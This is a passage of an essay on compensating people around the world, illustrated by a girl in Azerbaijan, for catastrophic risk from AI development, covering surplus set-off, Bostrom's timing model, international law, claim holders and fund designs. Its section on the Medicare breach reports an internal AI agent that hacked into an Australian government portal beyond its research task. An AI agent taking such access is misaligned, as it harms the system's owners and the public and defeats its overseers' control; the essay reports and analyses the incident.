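Even the $300 is open to dispute. The company chose its price, and deducting the surplus from her compensation would in effect raise that price afterwards. A baker whose van hits a customer can't pay her less because she has enjoyed his bread. But the baker's bread is unrelated to his driving, whereas chatbots and dangerous future systems come partly from the same research. A fund could reasonably estimate how much of the surplus people would have had anyway if companies had sold useful products without racing toward superintelligence,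 and it should deduct only the rest.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave American consumers a surplus of $97 billion in 2024. They asked users how much they would need to be paid to go without these tools for a month, then multiplied the average answer, $98, by 82 million users and 12 months. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

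These figures have serious limits. A few people who depend heavily on AI can greatly raise the average, and people may not know how well they would manage without it. The estimates also leave out losses, such as the income a translator lost when AI replaced her. A person might demand $98 to give up AI while her colleagues keep it, yet prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found this pattern with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but on average would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave it.

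If we accept the estimate anyway, the average American user gained about $1,180 in 2024. That would more than cancel a claim of $1,000. Cancelling the $100,000 claim for a 1% risk of extinction would take about 85 years of such benefits.

Benefits already received should be deducted from the claim before the fund divides its money, rather than from the payment. The difference matters when the fund is small. Suppose a fund can pay $61 on a claim of $100,000, and the claimant has already received $1,180 in benefits. Deducting the benefits from the claim lowers a proportional payment by about 72 cents. Deducting them from the $61 payment leaves the claimant with nothing, even though the company has met only a tiny part of the debt.

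The girl has few benefits to deduct from her claim in either case. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global north used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global south. About six in seven working-age people in the south therefore got no surplus from using it themselves. Some of them gained indirectly, for example from better weather forecasts, but nobody has measured this for each person. Porat and Posner mention the view that uncertainty about such benefits should count in the victim's favour because the wrongdoer is the one at fault.

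Poor users would also report smaller benefits in dollars, because each dollar matters more to them. A fund must then value lives and benefits on the same basis. Valuing rich users' lives at American rates but everyone's chatbots at one flat price would favour the rich. Poor users would gain if the fund valued all lives equally but measured benefits in local money.

Deducting each person's actual benefits would also discourage people from using AI, or at least from admitting it. Porat and Posner discuss the same problem with widows, who might put off remarrying if a new husband's income reduced their damages. They suggest a fixed deduction that doesn't depend on what the victim does. For AI, a fixed deduction for each country would reduce the girl's payment because of benefits that went to students in Baku. Since the deduction would change a small payment by less than a dollar, a fund could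 leave it out.

### Risky surgery and benefits still to come

The largest benefits developers could claim are in the future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a heart operation for a patient who will soon die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette used by Russell and others. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works he gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, including ageing.

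In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they have about 1,400 years left, because at that age fewer than one person in a thousand dies each year. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

This applies the first section's test of compensation, using years of life instead of money. Longer life would also satisfy the same-interest rule, which chatbots do not, because AI would be both endangering people's lives and helping them stay alive. It also fits Shiffrin's exception for rescue, because preventing death is more than a pure benefit.

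The 97% limit is only the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom isn't proposing a rule of compensation. The limit falls to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to the average life. It also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount future years by 3% annually, as some of his models assume, his formulas give a limit of about 44% for the 1,400-year case, with quality of life unchanged. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

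His other models cover when to launch rather than whether to. Waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the model without discounting is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%. In more detailed models, Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most once they have the real system to test.

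The model overstates the early harm of waiting. It converts an average of 40 years left to live into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die much later, when they are old. With the lower death rate, the same formula sets the launch point at when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but if the risk starts at 50%, the wait would still be well over a decade.

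Bostrom says that the best launch date differs between people. Old and sick people have reason to want an early launch because they can't wait long, and poor people do because they have more to gain from abundance. The girl is poor but young. Her chance of dying this year is probably lower than the 0.07% that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so starting this year instead of next doesn't improve her chance of survival. An 80-year-old in Baku might gain a great deal from the earlier start.

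Häggström discusses Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics object that the paper's model omits outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out people's concern for their children and for humanity's survival. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he stressed that it doesn't cover every important factor and that he had set aside the analysis from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might exist in future.

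Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected fraction of people killed, so a launch certain to kill half of humanity counts the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Treating the two as equal is a particular problem for compensation, because set-off requires the same person to bear the loss and receive the benefit. If half of humanity dies, the survivors may live for centuries, but their extra years can't compensate the dead.

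The argument also depends on the benefit arriving. Bostrom's models assume that the new medicine reaches everyone, and he leaves most questions about who gets the gains for others to answer. Suppose the girl has 70 years left and the risk is 10%. If she values 1,400 years at 20 times as much as 70, even a 0.6% chance of getting the medicine makes the gamble worthwhile for her. If she values them only twice as much, the chance must be at least 11%. Developers who want credit for future medicine could make the benefit less speculative by promising now to supply it to everyone.

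Courts disagree about whether patients should be compensated for an operation that saved them but that they would have refused. In Warren v. Schecter (1997), a surgeon cured a patient's ulcer but hadn't told her about some of the operation's risks, and she developed a bone disease. A California appeals court held that she could recover damages for all the resulting harm, although the operation had also helped her. An AI developer is in a worse position than that surgeon, whose patient had at least agreed to an operation.

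### Charging for harms while ignoring benefits

If benefits already received never reduce a claim, worthwhile projects can become unprofitable, a danger Bostrom and colleagues warn of in connection with their Risk Compensation Principle. The law already treats harms and benefits differently. Cooter and Porat (2019) explain in *Torts and Restitution* that courts make people pay for the harm they wrongfully cause but don't let them collect for benefits that others never requested.

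Suppose a project would earn a company $4 billion, expose outsiders to a risk worth $10 billion and bring them $15 billion of benefits. The world would gain $9 billion, but a company that had to pay for the whole risk would lose $6 billion and cancel the project. It would be better in this case to ignore both the harm and the benefit to outsiders. But if the benefit to outsiders were only $3 billion, the world would lose $3 billion, and charging the company for the risk would rightly stop the project.

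The benefits so far are much too small to offset claims over the risk from superintelligence. Americans receive a surplus of $172 billion a year, compared with claims of $820 trillion for a 1% risk of extinction. The warning therefore matters mainly if future benefits are likely and widely shared.

Even then, crediting a company for its benefits doesn't require paying the girl less. Porat and Posner consider a wrongful act that costs one person $100 and brings somebody else $80. They think the wrongdoer should end up paying only $20, which he can do by paying the victim the full $100 and recovering $80 from the person who gained. AI companies could likewise pay the girl in full and recover part of the cost from their users through higher prices, and governments whose citizens gain most from AI could cover another part through taxes.

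## People outside the countries where AI is developed

A government that taxes AI companies to pay for compensation will be tempted to spend the money at home. If the United States collected the sample windfall payment of $488 billion and shared it only among about 340 million Americans, each would get roughly $1,435, compared with $61 if everyone in the world shared it. American voters might well ask why the girl in Azerbaijan should get any of it.

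### Whether a border weakens a claim

Some philosophers think we owe more to fellow citizens than to foreigners. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that duties to reduce economic inequality exist only among people who share a state, because the state imposes its laws on them and claims to act in their name. David Miller, who defends special duties to fellow nationals, thinks we owe foreigners a decent minimum but not equality. On either view, Americans could keep most of the gains from AI if it were harmless.

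Neither philosopher says the same about harm. Nagel accepts that basic rights against violence don't depend on sharing a state. Miller argues in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) that nations can be responsible for repairing harm they do to outsiders. A factory that poisons a river owes something to the people downstream, even if they live in another country. If the girl has a claim, it comes from what the developers did to her, so it doesn't matter that she lives under a different government.

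Nationality can justify paying an American and not the girl only if the money isn't compensation. If mere risk harms nobody, as Stephen Perry argues, then paying the girl would be generosity, and a country may be generous to its own citizens first. But an American who has only been exposed to risk would have no claim to compensation either, and his $1,435 would be an ordinary public benefit.

Foreigners may even have the stronger claim. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin points out that states may do some things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners, such as taxing them or drafting them into the army. One explanation is that citizens share in the benefits of the system that burdens them. Americans who bear AI risk get roads and schools partly funded by taxes on AI companies, and the girl doesn't.

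### What the host country has contributed

The best argument for paying Americans more is based on their contribution rather than their nationality. They host much of the industry, their taxes fund research and subsidies, and those living near data centres may face noise and higher electricity prices.

Data centre noise and public subsidies are reasonable grounds for payment, but they are unrelated to the risk of catastrophe. Even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, the neighbours would still hear the noise and taxpayers would still have paid the subsidies. The neighbours should be able to claim compensation from whoever runs the data centre, and a Mexican family just across the border who heard the same noise would have the same complaint.

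Taxpayers who subsidise AI are more like shareholders than creditors. A bankrupt company pays its creditors before its shareholders. If the people exposed to AI risk are creditors, taxpayers should get a return on their subsidies only after the companies have paid everyone they endangered. At a 1% risk of extinction, those payments would total $820 trillion.

Contribution counts for more if we treat superintelligence as a joint project, like Anna and Beta's, in which each person's share depends on what she put in. Suppose, hypothetically, that American taxpayers have put in $50 billion, or about $147 each. Each American has also borne a risk worth $100,000, while the girl has only borne the risk. If we value their lives equally, the American's stake is about 0.15% larger than hers, which adds nine cents to a payment of $61. Even a contribution ten times as large would add less than a dollar.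 Subsidies also count against the government that pays them, because it helped create the danger.

There is still a political reason to favour Americans, because Congress might never approve a fund that sends 96% of its money abroad. If each American received twice as much as each foreigner, the payments would be about $117 and $58.50. Each foreigner would receive $2.50 less than under equal payments, which they might sensibly accept if the alternative were no fund.

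### Harm across borders in international law

States accepted long ago that they can owe compensation for harm beyond their borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. An arbitration tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In its final decision in 1941, it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It found Canada responsible for what it had allowed the company to do and set limits on the smelter's future emissions.

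The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied a similar duty to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It said states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A risk's probability and severity together determine whether it triggers the duty. The court also held that a state can be responsible even if many others contributed to the same harm. By the same reasoning, an AI-producing country could not excuse itself by pointing to its rivals.

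The opinion isn't binding and doesn't discuss AI. Its conditions for compensation would also be hard to meet, because a claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between a state's breach and her injury.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has written more general rules. Its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which describes catastrophic AI risk well. But they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. This would presumably include harm from an engineered virus, but less clearly harm from a cyberattack.

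Under the commission's 2006 principles, states should make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without proof of fault, require it to have insurance or other financial security, and find more money if that runs out. Foreign victims should get remedies at least as prompt, adequate and effective as those for local victims of the same incident. If an American AI system injured people in Boston and Baku, American courts should therefore treat both groups alike. But the principles are recommendations, and they cover only damage that has already happened.

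### A breach of duty without any damage

A duty to prevent harm applies before anyone gets hurt, so a state can breach it without causing damage. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had not properly informed and consulted it before authorising two mills on a river the countries share. In 2010, the International Court of Justice agreed but found no proof that Uruguay had broken its duties to protect the river from pollution. The court ordered no payment because it considered its finding of a breach a sufficient remedy.

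Under that precedent, the girl's country might win a ruling that the United States or China had wrongly endangered it, but no money. The ruling could still matter if it led that country to regulate its companies, since Hayenhjelm thinks that repairing a wrong requires an intention not to repeat it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. If they are right, a state that leaves the danger unregulated is breaking the law even if no catastrophe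 has occurred.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. The right to life is also harder to invoke from abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must consider people outside their territory whose lives their activities directly and foreseeably affect. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let a group of young Portuguese people sue other European countries over climate change, because they were outside those countries' jurisdiction. Even if states have a duty to regulate AI, that duty doesn't require them to pay the people it endangers. A government willing to bring a case for its people might also find no court to hear it, because neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

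### Suing a company from abroad

A foreigner whom AI has actually injured could instead sue the company. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, discusses an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead. Even a cross-border claim this simple, with one victim and one developer, raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and whose law they should apply.

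Many AI products involve more than one company. In another of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's openly available Llama models, and the chatbot gives out false health information. A patient can probably sue the local firm, but nobody knows whether Meta would be liable too. If the local firm has no money, she can get compensation only if Meta is liable.

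American courts have authority over a company in its home state, but they may dismiss a case they think belongs in another country. In Piper Aircraft v. Reyno (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less deference than an American's.

An American court applied this rule to the Bhopal disaster. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. India sued Union Carbide in New York and argued that its own courts could not handle such a case. In 1986, the judge sent the case to India anyway, on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of Indian courts. India had asked for more than $3 billion but settled in 1989 for $470 million, and in 2023 its Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

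One of the judge's reasons was that most of the witnesses and records were in India. In a case against an AI developer, the engineers and test results would probably be in California, so the argument for sending the case abroad would be weaker.

If a court in Azerbaijan heard the case and ruled for the girl, she might still not be paid. Unless the company had property in Azerbaijan, she would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. That court might refuse, because many US states don't enforce judgments from countries whose courts aren't impartial, and Azerbaijan's government controls its judges.

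### Europe's new rules and no-fault funds

People in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the product's complexity makes one too difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault.

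The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not exposure to a risk. It also does little for the girl, because European courts normally apply the law of the country where the victim lives if the product was on sale there.

Tran looks for alternatives in funds that pay victims without a lawsuit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and Covax, a programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set up a scheme for people injured by the vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove fault, and the scheme covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. An AI fund of this kind would spare the girl the problems the Bhopal victims faced.

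Nuclear liability law is one model for financing a compensation fund. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to buy private insurance of $50 million to $65 million, and the federal government guaranteed money beyond that. Tran doubts that governments should give AI companies the same guarantee, since the public would cover the losses while the companies kept the profits. This objection doesn't apply to a fund that the companies finance. But the vaccine and nuclear schemes compensate people only after an injury, so they are models for the part of a fund that covers survivable disasters, not for advance payments to everyone exposed.

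### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government computer system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

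OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address for tips from the public. The responsible agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. People can't claim compensation for an intrusion they don't know about, so a foreign victim may depend on the company to reveal its own wrongdoing.

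OpenAI had already apologised in a 28 September post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which also promised stronger safeguards and support for the country's cyber defences. Kwon apologised again at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future and support mandatory reporting of breaches.

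On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, including on companies that don't report incidents quickly. The government will also consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI from causing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

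That is close to the case of Smith, who did wrong even though his pistol was empty. But the proposed offence applies only if an AI model has engaged in harmful conduct, so a company that took the same chance and was lucky would have committed no crime.

The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, probably too late for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator article compiled partly with AI, reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution.

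The public argument was about prosecution and regulation, not compensation. That makes sense for patients, since the agent apparently didn't read their records. But the government had to investigate the breach and take the portal offline, and it could reasonably bill OpenAI for that work. There is precedent against paying for investigations, since the Trail Smelter tribunal refused to reimburse the United States for investigating the fumes. Even in Europe, the new directive would probably not cover such a case, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI had not released the model.

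Australia got an apology, an explanation and a promise of better conduct, which is roughly the remedy under international law when a breach causes little damage. It also had advantages that many countries lack. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to Sam Altman, and OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney to answer questions. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents. A small, poor country with few paying customers might have received only an email notifying it of the incident.

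## Individuals, communities or states as holders of the claim

When a driver injures a child, the child is the holder of the claim for compensation. Her parents, who sue on her behalf, are the claimants. If a bank looks after the money until she grows up, the bank is the recipient. One person often fills all three roles, but does not have to.

A girl in Azerbaijan can't realistically sue an American company, but her government might offer to sue on her behalf. If the claim is hers, the government has to act in her interest and account to her for any money it recovers. If the claim belongs to Azerbaijan, the government could drop it in return for cheap AI services, and she would have no right to object.

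### Billions of small claims

Individuals are the obvious holders of the claim, because they are the ones who would die. A state can lose its population only if individuals die. If the developers did wrong by risking people's lives without asking them, they wronged those people individually.

Individuals would struggle to press their claims. No lawyer would take a case worth $61. Even if an agency paid people without a lawsuit and spent only $20 checking each claim, eight billion claims would cost $160 billion to check, about a third of the sample windfall payment of $488 billion. Many claimants are children, who can't bring a case themselves.

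One solution is to let a representative pursue everyone's claims together, as lawyers do in class actions. This is cheaper and allows a settlement that binds everyone, whereas claimants acting separately could each refuse. But a representative may settle for too little. A lawyer who took 10% of a $488 billion settlement would earn almost $49 billion, although her clients would get only a tiny part of what they were owed, so someone independent would have to approve the terms.

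### States that claim for their citizens

International law already lets states represent their people through diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) define this as a state using diplomacy or the courts to hold another state responsible for wrongfully injuring one of its own nationals. The injured person must normally have tried the other country's courts first, and no rule of international law obliges her government to take up her case.

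Lawyers traditionally treated a claim that a state brings on behalf of one of its nationals as the state's own. In 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state that takes up a national's case is asserting its own rights. On that view, the state holds the claim, brings it and receives any compensation.

The more recent case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo fits this tradition less well. Diallo, a businessman from Guinea, had lived for 32 years in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo when the authorities there detained him for a total of 72 days and expelled him in 1996. Guinea sued in 1998 and eventually asked for $11.6 million. In its judgment on compensation, *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2012), the International Court of Justice awarded $85,000 for his suffering and damaged reputation and $10,000 for his belongings.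 The court ordered Congo to pay Guinea but said the money was intended to repair Diallo's injury. It treated the loss as his and Guinea as the claimant and recipient, though it did not order Guinea to pass the money on.

Guinea put its own costs at $500,000, more than five times the award, and the court refused to make Congo reimburse them. A state that claims for many people at once can spread such costs over all of them. If Azerbaijan spent $500,000 on a claim for its ten million people, it would spend five cents per person.

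### When the government is the problem

A government that wins compensation may keep it. A 2006 United Nations report on diplomatic protection found that national courts had mostly allowed this. After the First World War, British civilians sought a share of the reparations Germany had paid, and in 1932 British judges held that the Crown did not hold the money in trust for them. In the United States, money from such claims belongs to the government, and Congress has only a moral obligation to pay it out. Governments usually pass the money on, but they may settle for very little. According to the report, France's 1999 agreement with Russia gave up 99% of what French citizens and companies were owed.

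The International Law Commission now recommends, but does not require, that governments consult the injured people about what to claim and hand over the compensation, minus reasonable deductions. An AI fund could make both steps a condition of payment, but if it then cut off a government that stole the money, the girl would lose her share. The fund would need another way to reach her, such as paying her family directly by mobile phone. Even then, her government could block the payments or tax them away.

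Stateless people have no government to claim for them. Under the commission's articles, a state may take up the case of a stateless person or a recognised refugee who lives there lawfully and habitually, but it doesn't have to. A stateless person living in a country without permission would still have no state to claim for them. Stateless people can die in a catastrophe like anyone else, so a fund that pays only through states of nationality would exclude them for a reason unrelated to their claims.

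A state that promotes risky AI development is a poor representative too. Diplomatic protection works only against another state, so Americans can't use it against the United States. If the American government received $61 for each of its 340 million residents, it could spend the total, about $21 billion, on subsidies for the companies that endangered those residents. Other governments may have similar conflicts of interest. If Azerbaijan's oil fund owned a large stake in an AI company, the government would lose money by pressing its citizens' claims against that company.

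States can have claims of their own, such as Australia's for the cost of investigating the Medicare breach. But a government that also files claims on behalf of its citizens should keep the two separate, so that it doesn't settle its citizens' claims to recover its own costs.

### Compensation for the invasion of Kuwait

The largest test of states as claimants and recipients came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC), which paid people, companies and governments for their losses from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. That share was 30% at first and 3% by the end, according to Rudaw. UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022) reports that the commission received about 2.7 million claims worth $352.5 billion and approved about 1.5 million. The commission paid out $52.4 billion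 and made its last payment in January 2022.

The commission and the UN secretary-general thought processing every claim individually was unworkable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. Governments collected claims from their people, filed them together and later distributed the money. The commission sorted the claims into six categories.

| Category | Claims | Basis of payment |
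|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Kuwait or Iraq | Fixed sum |
| B | Serious injury, or the death of a spouse, child or parent | $2,500 per person, up to $10,000 per family |
| C | Individuals' losses up to $100,000 | Size of the loss |
| D | Individuals' larger losses | Size of the loss |
| E | Companies' losses | Size of the loss |
| F | Losses of governments and international organisations | Size of the loss |

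Fixed sums saved the commission from valuing each person's loss, and consolidated claims also saved time. Egypt's central bank filed one claim for 915,527 workers, mostly over transfers of earnings from Iraq that had never reached them. It asked for $491 million, and the commission awarded $84 million for 223,817 of the transfers, an average of $377 each.

The commission gave priority to individuals in categories A to C and spread the early money widely. MEES's *UNCC Awards $568Mn To Gulf War Claimants* (1997) reported that in October 1997 the commission announced initial payments of about $2,500 each to 228,575 people in category C. They received the rest of what they were owed later. The last claimant to be paid in full was Kuwait's national oil company.

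People without a government to represent them could still claim compensation. UNCC's *The Claims* explains that three UN agencies, including the one for Palestinian refugees, filed for those who couldn't go through a state. Kuwait filed 31,868 claims at $2,500 each for bedouns, stateless people living there, but under a special programme that the commission created only in 2004, nearly 14 years after the invasion.

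The commission also required governments to pay the money out, report on it and return what they couldn't deliver. According to UNCC's *Summary of compensation by category of claim* (2024), $50.2 million was no longer payable, mainly because nobody had found the claimants by a 2006 deadline. That is about 0.1% of the total, but enough to pay 20,000 people $2,500 each.

An AI fund could copy most of this process, but it should be more careful about letting states and companies claim alongside individuals. The New Arab's *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq* reports that the oil company received $14.7 billion. The Kuwaiti government received another $12.1 billion in category F, and together they got just over half of all the compensation. Injured people could claim for some of their losses in other categories, but the whole of category B, for serious injuries and deaths,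 came to $13.45 million, less than a thousandth of the oil company's award.

Iraq's oil revenue eventually covered every award, so paying companies and governments at most delayed payments to individuals. But if a windfall fund can pay only six cents per $100, compensating a state for lost tax revenue leaves less for people whose lives were in danger. Such a fund should pay individuals first and let states claim from whatever remains.

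### What a people can lose together

Some losses, such as the death of a language, are hard to assign to individuals. Khinalug is spoken by a few thousand people, mostly in one mountain village in Azerbaijan. Suppose AI tutors and assistants speak to the village's children only in Azerbaijani and English, and in two generations nobody speaks Khinalug. Everyone may be richer and better educated, and each villager has lost only one of the languages she might have used.

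The village might have a claim of its own. A sceptic would answer that a language has no feelings and a village has no life apart from its residents, so any loss must fall on individual people. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to accept both points in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a group can have a right to something its members can enjoy only together. The right rests on their combined interests, even if no single member's interest is strong enough to impose a duty on others. On this view, one speaker of Khinalug can't demand that a company support the language, but the speakers together might be able to.

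The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on a communal loss in Saramaka People v. Suriname (2007). The Saramaka, who number roughly 30,000, descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest. Suriname had let companies log their territory without properly consulting them. The Saramaka's leaders brought the case, and the court treated all members of the people as the injured party without requiring a list of names. It ordered Suriname to pay $75,000 for the timber and $600,000 for the damage to the people's land and way of life.

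All of the money went into a development fund for schools, housing, farming, health care, electricity and drinking water. A committee of three would run it, with one member chosen by the Saramaka, one by the government and one by both. If the award had been divided equally, each person would have received about $22, too little to replace the forest or pay for a school.

The court also held that if Suriname restricted the Saramaka's use of their land for a project, just compensation would include a reasonable share of the project's benefits. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that people who share a risk should share the gains. But the Saramaka's right came from their ownership of the land, and nobody has a comparable title to the systems AI companies build.

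Paying communities separately for extinction risk would largely count the same loss twice, because a person's claim for her life already covers the life she would have led in her village, including its language. But in a disaster that some people survive, a community can suffer a loss that adding up individual risks of death would miss. A pandemic that killed half of all English speakers would leave hundreds of millions, while one that killed half of all Khinalug speakers might leave too few to keep the language going.

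When compensation goes to communities, local leaders may favour their relatives, and people who have moved to the city may get nothing. Most people also belong to several communities, so paying every kind of group would give more to people who belong to more of them. A fund could limit these problems by paying every individual first and keeping a small amount for communal losses. One percent of the $488 billion would provide about $700,000 for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, slightly more than the Saramaka received.

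### Humanity and a trustee

If AI endangers everyone, perhaps the claim belongs to humanity as a whole. International law has a precedent in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which gives the rights to deep-seabed minerals to "mankind as a whole" and appoints an international authority to act on its behalf.

Treating humanity as the holder avoids dividing the claim among countries, and it suits a loss such as the end of all human culture, which no nation would suffer alone. But humanity can't complain about a bad trustee. If humanity were the only holder, a trustee could spend the entire fund on a space colony because that would help the species survive, and the girl would have no grounds to object. The trustee could also forgive the developers' debt if it thought faster progress would benefit humanity.

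One trustee acting for eight billion separate holders would be safer. It could negotiate with developers for everyone, while each person kept the right to challenge it if it neglected them. Pension fund trustees similarly invest everyone's money together but owe duties to each member.

### The Windfall Clause's three designs

One of the three bodies O'Keefe and colleagues sketch for distributing a company's windfall is a trust of this kind. All living people, or perhaps all adults, would be equal beneficiaries of their Windfall Trust. It could pay them or invest for them, and they could hold its trustees to account in court. To guard against a government seizing the money, companies could set up several trusts in different countries and stop paying any that fell under improper control.

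Their Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would instead have experts give grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar. Its safeguards are stricter than those of most charities. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country, and an outside party could sue them for straying from the fund's purpose. Such a fund might do more good than equal payments, but the girl would be a possible recipient of charity rather than someone the fund owed money. If the best projects were all in other countries, she might get nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a set amount for projects in every country, which would help her only if a project reached her village.

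The third design, the AI for Good Fund, would pay teams to use AI for goals such as better health and infrastructure. A board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would oversee the teams. Companies might be allowed to provide AI systems instead of some of the money if a team asked for them. Allowing this is reasonable for a donation but odd for compensation, because a company that had endangered people could pay part of its debt to them in its own products.

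Whether companies are making a donation or paying a debt also affects which criteria a design should meet. O'Keefe and colleagues want any design to be effective, accountable, legitimate and supported by the companies that pay. To win that support, they would consider giving companies some influence over how the money is spent. A donor can reasonably ask for this, but a debtor can't, just as a driver who has injured someone can't decide how the victim spends the damages. The legitimacy criterion fits compensation much better, since it would give everyone some voice and perhaps let individuals challenge the fund's management in court.

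All three designs are sketches, and later work has not settled the choice between them. A non-profit also called the Windfall Trust now studies ways to spread the gains from AI. Tran proposes no particular institution for harm that crosses borders, because it would be hard for states to agree on one.

### Cash or public goods

Cash lets people decide what they need and shows each person that the debt was owed to them, but delivering it everywhere is hard. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 1.3 billion adults had no account with a bank or mobile-money provider.

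Public goods can be worth more than the same amount of cash. Suppose the girl's village has 1,000 people, who would receive $61,000 in total, and a clean water supply would cost the same amount. If the water supply is worth $100 to the average villager, the village gains $39,000 by building it. If the villagers received cash instead, they might never build it, because each would hope that the others would pay.

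But some people may gain nothing even if the community benefits on average. A family with its own good well would get no benefit from the new water supply, and would have given up its compensation to improve its neighbours' water. If individuals hold the claims, the fund can't treat the water supply as payment to that family without its agreement.

Safety research avoids this problem because a lower risk of extinction benefits everyone who was exposed to it. However, developers already have a duty to make their systems safe. If they pay for the necessary tests out of the compensation fund, they are using the victims' money to do what they should have done at their own expense. The fund should pay only for research that goes beyond this duty, such as independent checks on developers' work.

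For local projects, the fund could pay cash by default and let people pledge their payments to a shared project, which would go ahead only if enough of them signed up. In the girl's village, the project needs $61,000 and one family of five refuses to pledge, which leaves it $305 short. The other 995 villagers could make up the difference by adding about 31 cents each, and the family would keep its money.

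## Future generations and the non-identity problem

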